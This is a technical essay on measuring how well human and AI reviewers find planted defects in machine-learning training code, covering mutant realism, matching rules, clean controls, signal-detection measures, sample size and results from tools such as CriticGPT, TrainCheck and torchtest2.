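Coupling strength is the share of the mutant's effects that the real fault also has. Overlap, the score used in the TensorMutation experiments, also takes into account effects that only the real fault has.

Suppose the bird classifier's test set has only two photographs, a heron and a wren. The original gets both right in all five runs. The real fault makes the classifier miss the heron in all five runs and the wren in one. The mutant makes it miss the heron in one run and the wren in two.

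| Photograph | Real fault | Mutant | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Wren | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Coupling strength is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67, meaning the real fault shares two thirds of the mutant's behavior. The mutant reproduces only a third of the real fault's behavior (0.4 ÷ 1.2), and overlap is 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or 0.29.

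Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski had enough data to rank 18 of DeepCrime's operators. Most had a median coupling strength above 0.5, and the highest reached about 0.6, but their median overlap was only about 0.15 to 0.25.

If a mutant has a coupling strength of 0.55 and an overlap of 0.2, the two formulas imply that it reproduces about 24 per cent of the real fault's effect, and that the real fault's total effect is about 2.3 times as large as the mutant's. A gap of this size could arise because DeepCrime searches for mutants that are hard to kill, and because many of the real programs had several things wrong with them. The 86 faults make 151 entries when each is counted under every category that applies. Many of the faulty programs were more than one small edit away from the corrected version, which also weakens the competent programmer hypothesis for training code.

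Low overlap matters if someone uses mutants to predict how a fault will affect a model. It matters less for choosing tests, because an input that exposes a mutant still has a fair chance of exposing the real fault.

DeepCrime's mutants were more realistic than DeepMutation++'s. They had the highest median coupling strength for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median overlap for 64. The researchers counted ties in DeepCrime's favour, but the differences on both measures were also significant in statistical tests that did not depend on this choice. This is encouraging for auditors, who could not use DeepMutation++'s faults in a code audit anyway.

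Some of the measured agreement may be due to chance. Suppose every version of the classifier gets a blurred photograph right in 60 per cent of runs, and errors in different runs are independent. Even if the mutation does no harm, the original will be right and the mutant wrong in 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 per cent, of paired runs, and each of these counts as killing the mutant. The photograph will kill the real fault with the same probability, so it will count as perfect agreement. The researchers fixed the random seeds, which helps make runs repeatable, but a harmless edit to the code can still change how training proceeds.

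The ranking of the operators adds to this concern. Removing the validation data had one of the highest median coupling strengths, yet in the TensorMutation experiments it usually left the trained weights unchanged. DeepCrime discards mutants it cannot kill, so the ranked mutants did differ from the originals. But a mutant with a tiny effect can still have a high coupling strength, because the formula does not count anything the real fault does beyond that effect.

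Mutants resembled faults in the training data less closely than they resembled faults in the program. Their overlap with the data faults stayed below 0.4 for every tool. This is a serious weakness because problems with training data ranked first in the developer survey by Humbatova and colleagues.

The measures were uninformative for a few faults. In one case, the original and the faulty program both classified every test input correctly, so every killing probability was zero. In another, with only 20 training examples, the faulty program was right about 60 per cent of the time, but every DeepCrime mutant scored 100 per cent. The researchers recommend checking, before making any mutants, that the test can detect differences. The same check would be sensible before planting defects for an audit.

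### Which real faults researchers can study

All these comparisons depend on real faults that researchers can reproduce, and there are few of them. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* cites two earlier counts. Morovati and colleagues (2023) found that only 3.48 per cent of GitHub issues and 2.93 per cent of Stack Overflow posts about deep learning faults were reproducible. Jahangirova and colleagues (2024) could reproduce only 52 per cent of the faults in collections that other researchers had prepared.

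Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski began with 221 faults in their four collections and kept 86. They excluded faults that crashed the program beyond recovery, had no test data, involved a task other than classification, or would not run in the software they used. The programs they kept had 3 to 29 layers. A fault that appears only after weeks of training on hundreds of GPUs would be unlikely to enter such a sample.

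Ordinary software has the same problem to a lesser degree. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. They could compile the code before and after the change in 836 cases, reproduce the fault with a test in 437, and separate the fix from unrelated edits in 357.

These samples also leave out every silent defect that nobody has noticed, so no study can compare planted defects directly with the kind that auditors may most want reviewers to find.

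### What a reader sees

All these studies treat a planted fault as realistic if it affects tests in the same way as a real one, but the two may look very different to a reviewer reading the code. In the example from Ojdanic and colleagues, the mutant contains a check that always passes, which most programmers would find odd at once. In the real fault, the check is missing, so the reader has to realise that the program needs one. Both faults fail the same tests, but the mutant is probably much easier to spot.

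A fault in training code can behave realistically and still be impossible to recognise. Changing the dropout rate had the highest median overlap with real faults of any DeepCrime operator, but a reader would need evidence of the intended rate to recognise the change.

Planted code can also look artificial. Bundt and colleagues note that planted bugs may use obviously auto-generated variable names or pass data around in ways that don't fit the rest of the code. A reviewer could learn to look for these signs and get a high detection rate without becoming better at finding native defects.

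The BLEU score counts shared sequences of symbols, so it does not measure how suspicious a fault looks to a reader. The realism ratings for BuggyMLE are closer to what an auditor needs, but they came from one language model and one practitioner, both judging bugs they had been shown.

A better test would mix planted defects with real ones from a project's history and give them to experienced reviewers who don't know which are which. The auditor could compare the detection rates for the two kinds, then ask the reviewers to guess which defects were planted. The test could include many defects that researchers cannot reproduce, because reviewers need only the faulty code and the auditor can locate each defect from its later fix.

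## Scoring a reviewer

To compare detection rates, the auditor needs a rule for when a reviewer has found a defect. A reviewer might suspect that something is wrong, locate the faulty code, explain what is wrong with it, or repair it. The same review can get very different scores depending on which of these the auditor counts as finding the defect.

### Suspecting, locating, explaining and repairing

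Suppose the bird classifier uses its first 8,000 photographs for training and the next 1,000 for the final test. The auditor edits line 42 of the splitting code so that the test set starts 200 photographs too early. Those 200 photographs are now in both sets, and the reported accuracy rises from 80 per cent to 84.

A reviewer writes that the test accuracy looks suspiciously high compared with the validation accuracy, and that the fault is in line 42. He thinks the programmer forgot to shuffle the photographs before splitting them, and recommends adding a shuffle. He has the right line but the wrong explanation, and shuffling would only change which 200 photographs are in both sets. If this is the only seeded defect, his detection rate is 100 per cent when the auditor counts suspicions or locations, and zero when the auditor counts explanations or repairs.

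Reviewers can also skip steps. For example, a reviewer who compares the image files can report that 200 photographs are in both sets without knowing which line of code put them there.

AI systems can find more defects than they repair. For the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, the organisers inserted 70 vulnerabilities into 54 million lines of code. The competing AI systems found 54 (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent). These totals pool all the teams, so they do not measure any single system's detection rate.

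The contest scored discovery and repair separately, but its designers had trouble measuring them independently. According to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, the semifinal required each system to prove vulnerabilities itself, which held back systems that were good at patching but poor at discovery. In the final, the organisers tested every patch against the proofs from all the teams.

Repair also needs a definition, because a program's score can recover while bugs remain, as often happened in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues.

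How to score a review depends on how people will use it. A suspicion is enough to earn credit when the review is used to decide whether to pause an expensive training run and investigate. If a programmer will act on a comment without further checks, the comment needs a correct explanation, because a wrong one leads to a wrong repair.

### Matching rules

The auditor also needs a matching rule for deciding whether a report counts as finding a given defect. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, uses a points system that a script can apply. A report earns 3 points if it names the defect's exact line, or 1 point if it names a line within five of it. It earns up to 4 points in proportion to the share of the answer key's keywords it contains, and 1 point for naming the right type of error. A report with at least 2 points counts as a match.

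Under this rule, the reviewer who reported a missing shuffle at line 42 gets credit for the line number alone. Another reviewer might write that the model has already seen some of the pictures used for grading. She understands the defect but names no line, and if she also uses none of the key's words, she gets no credit, even with a point for the type of error. Song acknowledges that a report can get credit for its line number without identifying the error, and did not check the matches by hand. The answer key was in Korean, while many of one reviewer's reports were in English, so the keyword test may have missed correct reports.

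A language model can compare meanings instead of words, but its verdicts depend on the model and its instructions. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) collected 174 proposed code changes that had each introduced a known bug into an open-source project. GPT-5.2 reviewed the changes once, and three other models then judged the same comments under three differently worded prompts. The share of bugs that GPT-5.2 was credited with finding ranged from 21.8 to 31.0 per cent (38 to 54 bugs), depending on the judge and the prompt. Two of the three judges credited fewer bugs under the "lenient" prompt than under the standard one, so an auditor should test a scoring rule on sample reports before assuming it is as strict or lenient as its name suggests.

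Human judges disagree as well. In the same study, three experienced developers sorted 60 comments from a separate set of reviews, which GPT-5.2 had produced by critiquing and revising its own work. They labelled each comment as a hit on the known bug, another valid suggestion, or noise, and any two of them agreed on 48 to 75 per cent of the comments. Comparisons between reviewers depend less on the judge than absolute rates do. Every judge in the study found that each of the four reviewing models caught more bugs when it critiqued and revised its own review. An auditor comparing reviewers should therefore use the same judge for all of them.

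*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. A report counts as a match only if its explanation is consistent with the known evidence, including the patch that fixed the vulnerability. The judge comes from a different model family than the reviewers, and a person rechecks every match. These checks guard against undeserved credit, but the detection rate can still be too low if the judge wrongly rejects correct reports.

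Vague reports are the hardest to match. A reviewer might advise the programmer to check the data split for leakage, which is sensible for almost any training pipeline. The auditor can ask whether the report would be equally true of the clean code. The advice about leakage would apply equally well to the clean code, so it should not count as an explanation of the defect. A report that the test set starts before the training set ends should count, because it would be false of the clean code.

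### Clean controls

A reviewer who flags every line of a program will find every defect in it, so a detection rate means little without a measure of false alarms.

Milder forms of this strategy also raise the rate. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) describes a model from the GPT-4 family trained to criticise code. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. The researchers could trade thoroughness against spurious claims by adjusting how strongly their search method favoured long critiques.

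The auditor can measure false alarms by including clean controls, which are pieces of code with no planted defect. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that a model judging code without running it may reject a correct program, for example by applying a requirement that nobody set. *CR-Bench-v2* has no clean controls, so it cannot measure how often its reviewers would reject correct code.

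The most informative control is the same code without the seeded defect, because the two versions differ in nothing else. A reviewer who relies on general impressions, such as untidy code, will treat both versions alike. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did no better than guessing at telling vulnerable functions from their repaired versions. Those models are now old, but comparing paired versions is still useful.

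No reviewer should see both the seeded and clean versions of the same code. *TREAT* (2025), a framework for testing code models, shows the model the vulnerable function and the patched one together, so the model can compare them and find the lines that differ. An auditor can instead give the seeded version to half of the reviewers and the clean version to the other half.

If only the faulty versions contain edits, a reviewer may learn to recognise edits instead of defects. The auditor can reduce this risk by adding harmless edits of similar size to the control versions. McAleese and colleagues checked for the problem by training models to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Small models did poorly, although larger ones did better.

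### ROC curves and d′

Suppose an auditor gives two reviewers the same 100 faulty changes and 100 clean ones. The first reviewer flags 70 of the faulty changes and 20 of the clean ones, and the second flags 90 and 47. The second reviewer has the higher detection rate, but may just be more willing to flag any change.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and attention, separates ability from readiness to raise an alarm. *Beyond detection rate* explains that the theory assumes each item gives the observer some evidence. In an audit, faulty changes tend to give more evidence of a defect than clean ones, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer flags every change whose evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms.

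The measure of ability is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the average evidence from faulty changes and from clean ones, in standard deviations. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of visual perception, gives the formulas for d′ and for the criterion, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of faulty changes that the reviewer flags, and F is the share of clean changes that the reviewer flags. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the first reviewer, d′ is 0.524 − (−0.842), or about 1.37. The table adds a third, more cautious reviewer.

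| Reviewer | Faulty changes flagged | Clean changes flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| First | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Second | 90% | 47% | 1.36 | −0.60 |

The three reviewers are almost equally good at telling faulty changes from clean ones, although their detection rates range from 40 to 90 per cent. They differ in c, which is higher for a reviewer who needs more evidence before flagging a change. A reviewer who flags 70 per cent of both faulty and clean changes has a d′ of zero.

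A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the same trade-off. The auditor asks a reviewer to rate how suspicious each change is, then plots H against F for every rating threshold. Guessing gives a diagonal line, and a better reviewer's curve bends further towards the corner where H is 1 and F is 0. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty change gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen clean one. If the evidence from both kinds of change follows normal distributions with the same spread, a d′ of 1.37 corresponds to an area of about 0.83. The area does not depend on that assumption, so it is the safer measure when the auditor has ratings.

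These measures need care in an audit because d′ can depend on the number of clean changes used as controls. If the reviewer flags none of them, z(F) is minus infinity, so researchers commonly count the zero as half a false alarm. With an H of 70 per cent, d′ is then about 2.5 for 20 controls and 3.1 for 100.

The auditor must also choose the unit for counting false alarms. Twenty false alarms are 20 per cent of 100 clean changes but 0.2 per cent of 10,000 clean lines. Changes are usually the better unit, because a programmer accepts or rejects a change as a whole.

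Finally, a reviewer may flag a faulty change without noticing its defect. Suppose the first reviewer flags a fifth of all changes for imaginary reasons. He could then flag 70 per cent of the faulty changes while noticing only 62.5 per cent of the defects, because he would also flag a fifth of the remaining 37.5 per cent by chance. A matching rule that requires a correct explanation excludes these chance hits.

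### Reports of native defects

A report that matches nothing in the answer key may describe a native defect, in which case the reviewer deserves no penalty. Song's script counts such reports as false alarms. Pereira and colleagues put them in a broad class of valid suggestions, along with comments on style, and report the share of a reviewer's comments that are either hits or valid suggestions. That share depends even more on the judge than the detection rate does. When different judges scored the same GPT-5.2 comments, it ranged from 15.4 to 99.1 per cent.

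DARPA counted native defects separately. Besides the planted vulnerabilities, the teams found 18 real ones that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11.

Suppose a reviewer of a program with 20 seeded defects makes 30 reports. Fourteen match the key, six describe native defects, and ten are wrong. The detection rate is 14 out of 20. It excludes the six native defects because nobody knows how many native defects the program contains. They do count as correct reports, so the share of reports that are correct is 20 out of 30, or 67 per cent. An auditor who treated every unmatched report as a false alarm would put that share at 14 out of 30, or 47 per cent.

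Somebody therefore has to examine the unmatched reports, preferably without knowing who wrote them. For training code, they can correct the alleged defect and train again, or test the claim directly, for example by searching for photographs that appear in both sets. If there are too many reports to examine, a random sample will do. Once the auditor has confirmed a native defect, every other reviewer who reported it should be scored the same way, and a control that contains it no longer counts as clean. The confirmed native defects also help estimate how many remain undiscovered.

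Checks of this kind can find many problems. McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on ChatGPT training examples that a human rater had called flawless. Where the critic claimed to find a problem, people reviewed the example again with the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases they found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 per cent of the supposedly flawless examples. Most of the examples were not code, and the critique may have persuaded some people of problems that were not there.

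### Sample size

If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 seeded defects, the detection rate is 70 per cent, but another 20 defects of the same kind might have given 12 or 16. A confidence interval shows which long-run rates fit the result reasonably well. For small samples, a good choice is the Wilson interval. If the reviewer finds a share p of n defects, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

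where z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent, so the reviewer might miss half of such defects or only one in seven. Finding 140 of 200 would narrow it to between 63 and 76 per cent.

A perfect score also needs a confidence interval. A reviewer who misses 5 per cent of defects has about a 4.6 per cent chance (0.95⁶⁰) of finding 60 in a row. Zero misses in 60 defects therefore supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 5 per cent. To support a claim that it is below 1 per cent, the auditor would need about 300 defects without a miss.

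Comparing reviewers also requires many defects. In the study by Pereira and colleagues, GPT-5.2 found 2.9 to 5.7 percentage points more of the bugs when it revised its own review, depending on the judge. Even with 174 bugs, none of these gains was statistically significant.

These calculations assume that each defect is an independent trial. Defects in the same repository are not independent, because a reviewer who misunderstands the data format or runs out of time may miss all of them. If each repository contains m defects and the correlation between outcomes in the same repository is ρ, then n defects provide about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 20 defects in four repositories and a correlation of 0.3, this is 20 ÷ 2.2, or about nine. The interval around 70 per cent then runs from about 38 to 90 per cent. Placing each of the 20 defects in a different repository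 would avoid this loss of information.

When the correlation is unknown, the auditor can use a bootstrap. This means drawing repositories at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the audit, then recalculating the detection rate. After perhaps 1,000 repeats, the middle 95 per cent of the rates form the interval. Pereira and colleagues resampled whole code changes in this way, but 63 of their 174 changes came from one project, Django, so their intervals may still be too narrow for predicting performance on other projects.

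Reviewing the same defect repeatedly does not increase the number of defects in the sample. Song ran each reviewer three times on 30 documents and programs, then averaged the runs and based the main statistical tests on 30 observations instead of 90.

### How often an alarm is right

A programmer who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right. This depends on how common defects are, as well as on the reviewer. If a share b of all changes are faulty, the share of flags that are right is

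bH ÷ (bH + (1 − b)F)

The first reviewer in the table flags 70 per cent of faulty changes and 20 per cent of clean ones. If half the changes are faulty, then in every 200 changes the reviewer flags 70 faulty ones and 20 clean ones, so 78 per cent of the flags are correct. If one change in 100 is faulty, then in every 10,000 changes the reviewer flags 70 of the 100 faulty ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about 3 per cent of the flags are then correct, and a programmer would have to investigate about 29 flags to find one defect.

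The reviewer is equally good in both cases. For half of his flags to be right when one change in 100 is faulty, he would have to cut his false alarm rate from 20 per cent to about 0.7 per cent while still catching 70 per cent of the defects. The cautious reviewer does better here than the other two, but only about 7 per cent of her flags would be right.

Benchmarks often contain about as many faulty examples as clean ones. *TREAT* balances one of its test sets this way to keep its comparisons stable. A balanced set is an efficient way to estimate H and F, but the share of its alarms that were right is almost useless for predicting the share in daily use. To estimate that share, the auditor should put H and F into the formula with a realistic value of b. The result assumes that the reviewer behaves the same way when defects are rare, which may not be true.

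### What an audit report must state

Readers can interpret a detection rate only if the audit report also states:

- how many defects the auditor seeded, of what kinds, and in how many repositories
- whether a reviewer had to suspect, locate, explain or repair a defect to get credit
- the matching rule, who or what applied it, and how often judges agreed
- the number of clean controls, the false alarm rate and the unit for counting false alarms
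- what happened to unmatched reports, and how many proved to be native defects
- a confidence interval that allows for defects in the same repository
- the share of reviewed changes that were faulty, and what reviewers knew about it
- how much time reviewers had, whether they could run the code, and whether they knew what score to expect

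## How well people, models and automatic checks find planted defects

### People

Medical journals have tested large numbers of reviewers with planted errors. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the British Medical Journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a review noticed an average of two weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports did not help them find more.

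Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, gave 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors, or 29 per cent. Some reviewers then received training, but it had little effect. The averages for the next two papers were 2.7 and 3.0.

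These low rates partly reflect the task. A journal reviewer advises an editor whether to publish, and one fatal flaw is enough to justify rejection. The error that reviewers noticed most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60 per cent of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the others. Someone who has found a reason to reject a paper may not list its other faults, so an auditor who wants a detection rate should explicitly ask reviewers to list every defect.

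Experiments with code have also found that people miss many errors. Myers (1978), in *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections*, asked 59 experienced professionals to look for errors in a small program with 15 known ones. The average participant found about a third, and individual results varied greatly. Pairs who worked separately and then pooled their findings got the best results for the effort. If two reviewers each independently find a third of the errors, together they should find 1 − (2/3)², or about 56 per cent. In practice they will usually find fewer, because both tend to notice the easy ones.

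In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1987) compared reading code with two ways of testing it, using 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students. The professionals found more faults by reading than by running tests. The readers also estimated most accurately what share of the faults they had found. However, the programs were at most a few hundred lines long, and anyone could work out their correct output, which is rarely possible for a training pipeline.

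There is much less evidence for machine learning code. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* describes a trial of UMLAUT, a tool that monitors a network during training and warns of likely mistakes. The trial involved 15 people and six planted bugs in two deep learning programs, and it mainly tested whether developers found the tool useful. None of these studies measured how many defects experienced engineers find when they review a whole training pipeline without such help.

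### Language models

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI directly compared how well people and models find inserted bugs. Contractors inserted bugs into short pieces of Python code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors reviewed the code. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. Ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, the version trained to criticise code, both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did.

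McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons why the contractors found fewer bugs than the models. The most important was that the contractors made fewer comments. They also sometimes lacked necessary knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to spot. The researchers think some people could outperform the models, but consider these contractors representative of those who provided feedback for training ChatGPT.

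The choice of bugs made the test harder for the models, because the contractors who inserted the bugs were supposed to check that a model missed each one in at least one of three attempts. But CriticGPT had trained on bugs from the same process, which may explain some of its success.

The models' advantage over the contractors was smaller on natural errors, which ChatGPT had made without anyone inserting them. Judges preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80 per cent of the time for code with inserted bugs, but they preferred CriticGPT's only 63 per cent of the time for code with natural errors. The natural errors were easier for people to find, because an earlier rater had already noticed every one. An audit that used only inserted bugs would therefore have overstated the models' advantage.

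Those models are now obsolete, and results since then vary widely with the task. GPT-5.2 found 22 to 31 per cent of known bugs in the study by Pereira and colleagues, while Claude Opus 5.5 found 81 per cent of planted bugs in BuggyMLE's ten-bug repositories. Opus 5.5 could run the code and knew what score to aim for, so this difference does not show that planted bugs are easier to find.

*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* compares planted and real faults more closely, although it used GPT-4, which is also old. The researchers gave the model 13 of DeepCrime's mutants and nine faulty programs from Stack Overflow. They told it each network's task, suggested that the design or settings might be wrong, and asked for a list of faults. One researcher then matched the answers to a set of fault types, such as "wrong learning rate".

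The table compares GPT-4 with four specialised tools. Recall is the share of a program's actual fault types that the tool reported, and precision is the share of the reported types that were right. All figures are percentages.

| Tool | Recall, mutants | Precision, mutants | Recall, real faults | Precision, real faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 36 | 62 | 42 |
| DeepFD | 31 | 11 | 30 | 30 |
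| Neuralint | 31 | 31 | 8 | 13 |
| UMLAUT | 31 | 27 | 7 | 11 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 23 | 23 | 4 | 11 |

GPT-4 named the planted fault every time, but it gave an average of six or seven answers per program. All the programs were faulty, so the study cannot show how many faults GPT-4 would have reported in a correct one.

Part of the gap between mutants and real faults arises because the answer key listed only one fix for each fault, although a poorly performing network can often be fixed in several ways. The researchers searched for other combinations of settings that worked at least as well, and found an average of 28 for each real fault. When they accepted any of these as a correct diagnosis, GPT-4's recall on real faults rose to 79 per cent. An auditor who plants poor settings should expect the same problem.

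The real programs also had up to five faults each, while every mutant had one. But this cannot explain GPT-4's worst result, on a program whose only fault was its learning rate. GPT-4's average recall on that program was 10 per cent over ten attempts, although it always recognised the fault in the two mutants with a wrong learning rate. Those mutants came from programs for MNIST and Reuters, two datasets common in tutorials, and the prompt named the dataset if it was well known. GPT-4 may have noticed that the learning rates differed from the usual settings for these datasets, which would not help it with an unfamiliar pipeline.

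The repair experiments support this explanation. GPT models typically restored all of the accuracy lost to a fault, but on average only 18 per cent of their successful repairs to mutants reversed the planted fault. The repaired networks for all seven mutants of the Reuters program reached 81 per cent accuracy, although each mutant had a different fault. Early tests showed that pointing out the faulty settings hardly changed the models' answers. The models seem to have replaced the settings with generally good ones instead of finding the fault.

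### Checks during training

Automatic checks can test for symptoms that someone reading the code would not see. In 2022, the AI company Hugging Face was training BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion weights, on 384 GPUs. Each GPU held part of the model, but certain small layers were supposed to be identical on several GPUs. A bug limited the size of the gradients for those layers only on the first GPU, so the copies diverged. The loss looked normal, and the developers did not notice the problem for ten days.

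Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, built TrainCheck to catch such errors. (A different group built TTrace.) TrainCheck runs programs believed to be correct, such as a library's official examples, and records their function calls and the changes to the model and optimiser. It then looks for rules that always hold in these records, along with the conditions under which they apply, and checks new training runs against them. For example, the function for clearing old gradients should actually set them to zero or remove them, and layers copied across GPUs should stay identical.

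To test TrainCheck, its developers reproduced 20 real silent errors. TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each within one training step of the bug taking effect. It identified the exact cause in ten cases and came close to it in the other eight. Detectors that looked for unusual patterns in the loss, accuracy or gradients caught only two of the 20, both when the model had stopped learning. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) reports that developers still rely mainly on such coarse signals.

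TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real errors, or 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 70 to 97 per cent. Because the errors were not planted, the result does not depend on planted bugs resembling real ones. However, like other collections of real faults, this one leaves out errors that nobody has noticed.

TrainCheck missed two errors. In one, the program miscalculated how many steps to train for and stopped early, but every step it took was correct. TrainCheck does not track ordinary numbers such as a step count, because doing so would slow training too much. The other error affected only how the model was saved to a file. TrainCheck would probably also miss a flipped reward or a leak of test data, because the optimiser could follow all the usual rules while learning from the wrong reward or data.

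The developers also collected 88 silent errors to see where they came from. User code and the training framework each accounted for 32 per cent, mathematical operations and hardware for 12 per cent each, the compiler for 8 per cent, and other causes for the rest. Someone who reads only the user's code could therefore find at most about a third of these errors. User code may account for a larger share in practice, because 70 of the 88 came from software projects' public issue lists, where people are more likely to report faults in a library than mistakes in their own programs.

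### Checks before training

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes a tool that runs 18 checks on a model and a single batch of data, usually in about a second. One check tests whether the prediction for one image depends on the others in the batch. It replaces the first image with a copy of the second and compares the outputs for the remaining images before and after. The outputs changed in a public model called GCViT because its code matched information from one image with parts of another. This was a real bug that would not show up in a plot of the loss or accuracy.

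Gwardys evaluated the tool by planting 17 kinds of silent bug in working models. To check that the tool wasn't just tuned to the test, he froze it and ran it on 191 models from families not used to develop it. A tool got credit only if it flagged the faulty model but not the healthy one. "Overfitting one batch" is Karpathy's check of whether a model can memorise a few examples.

| Method | Planted bugs detected | Healthy models that set off an alarm |
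|---|---|---|
| torchtest2 | 78% | 6% |
| Monitoring the first 100 training steps | 48% | 13% |
| The original torchtest (2019) | 40% | 24% |
| Overfitting one batch | 22% | 0% |
| Running one training step | 0% | 0% |

The 6 per cent figure overstates how often torchtest2 raises false alarms. Gwardys ran the healthy models with three random seeds and examined all 14 that failed at least once. In eight of them, the tool had correctly reported something unusual, such as a language model that ignored the instruction to skip padding (the filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long). Five were false alarms, and the last failed because of how he had shrunk the model for the test.

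The results for real bugs were very different. Gwardys examined 28 reproduced bugs from Stack Overflow, of which nine were silent. No tool that tests only the model could find six of those nine, or 15 of the 18 errors in TrainCheck's public collection. These bugs were in places such as the training loop, the data loading and the communication between GPUs. In one Stack Overflow case, the program shuffled the inputs and the labels separately, so they no longer matched.

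Gwardys could reproduce five of the six remaining bugs, and the tool flagged all five. The sixth needed an old version of a library. The tool therefore caught five of 27 real silent bugs, or 19 per cent, compared with 78 per cent of the planted ones. Most of this difference arises because the planted bugs were of 17 chosen kinds, each with at least one check designed to catch it. Reports of an automatic checker's detection rate should therefore include the share of real defects that fall within its scope.

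### Running the code and having more time

The same reviewer can get very different results under different conditions. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic code reviewer at OpenAI. Many earlier systems showed the model only the changed lines and sometimes a little of the surrounding code. When the researchers gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. They made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

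Running the program should help reviewers of training code a great deal, because comparing the image files in the training and test sets reveals a leak that a reader would have to infer from the splitting code. Professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment did better by reading code than by testing it, but the experiment tested each method separately, and a reviewer with access to the code and a computer can use both.

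Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much computation their reviewer could use. Even with little computation, it found a large share of the serious problems in the test, and more computation mainly reduced false alarms. As computation was reduced, performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people. A rate measured on human code may therefore be too high for an audit of AI-written training code.

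The experiment may underestimate the value of extra time because it counted only problems that an earlier version of the reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Anything else the newer reviewer found with more time did not count. But more time does not guarantee a thorough review. The contractors who spent 50 minutes on a short piece of code still made fewer comments than the models.

### Deciding what is worth reporting

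Instructions change the detection rate too. OpenAI deliberately made its reviewer miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues propose that a comment is worth making if the following is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The reviewer should speak up when p is greater than (V + A) ÷ (S + A), where p is the probability that the comment is right, S is the time saved if it is, V is the time spent checking it, and A is the harm from a false alarm, expressed as an equivalent amount of time. If checking takes half an hour and a false alarm does harm equivalent to another half hour, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10.5, or about 10 per cent, for a bug that would waste ten hours. It is 67 per cent for a bug that would waste one hour and 0.1 per cent for one that would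 ruin a training run worth 1,000 hours.

A reviewer tuned for everyday code changes may not mention a suspicion that would be worth raising before an expensive training run. The auditor should give reviewers the same instructions they will have in practice, so that the audit measures the threshold they will use for reporting problems.

### Rare defects

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did.

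Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that people are less willing to report a target when targets are rare, but are no worse at telling images with a target from images without one. In an audit, a similar shift could lower a reviewer's detection rate from 70 to 40 per cent, the rates of the first reviewer and the cautious reviewer in the d′ example.

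Haste may be part of the reason people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people change their answer after pressing a key, and the extra misses largely disappeared. Code review is slower than pressing a key, so an experiment with pictures cannot show how large the effect would be in code review. A language model that reviews each change in a fresh session has no record of how rare defects have been, so it should be less affected, unless its instructions state how many to expect.

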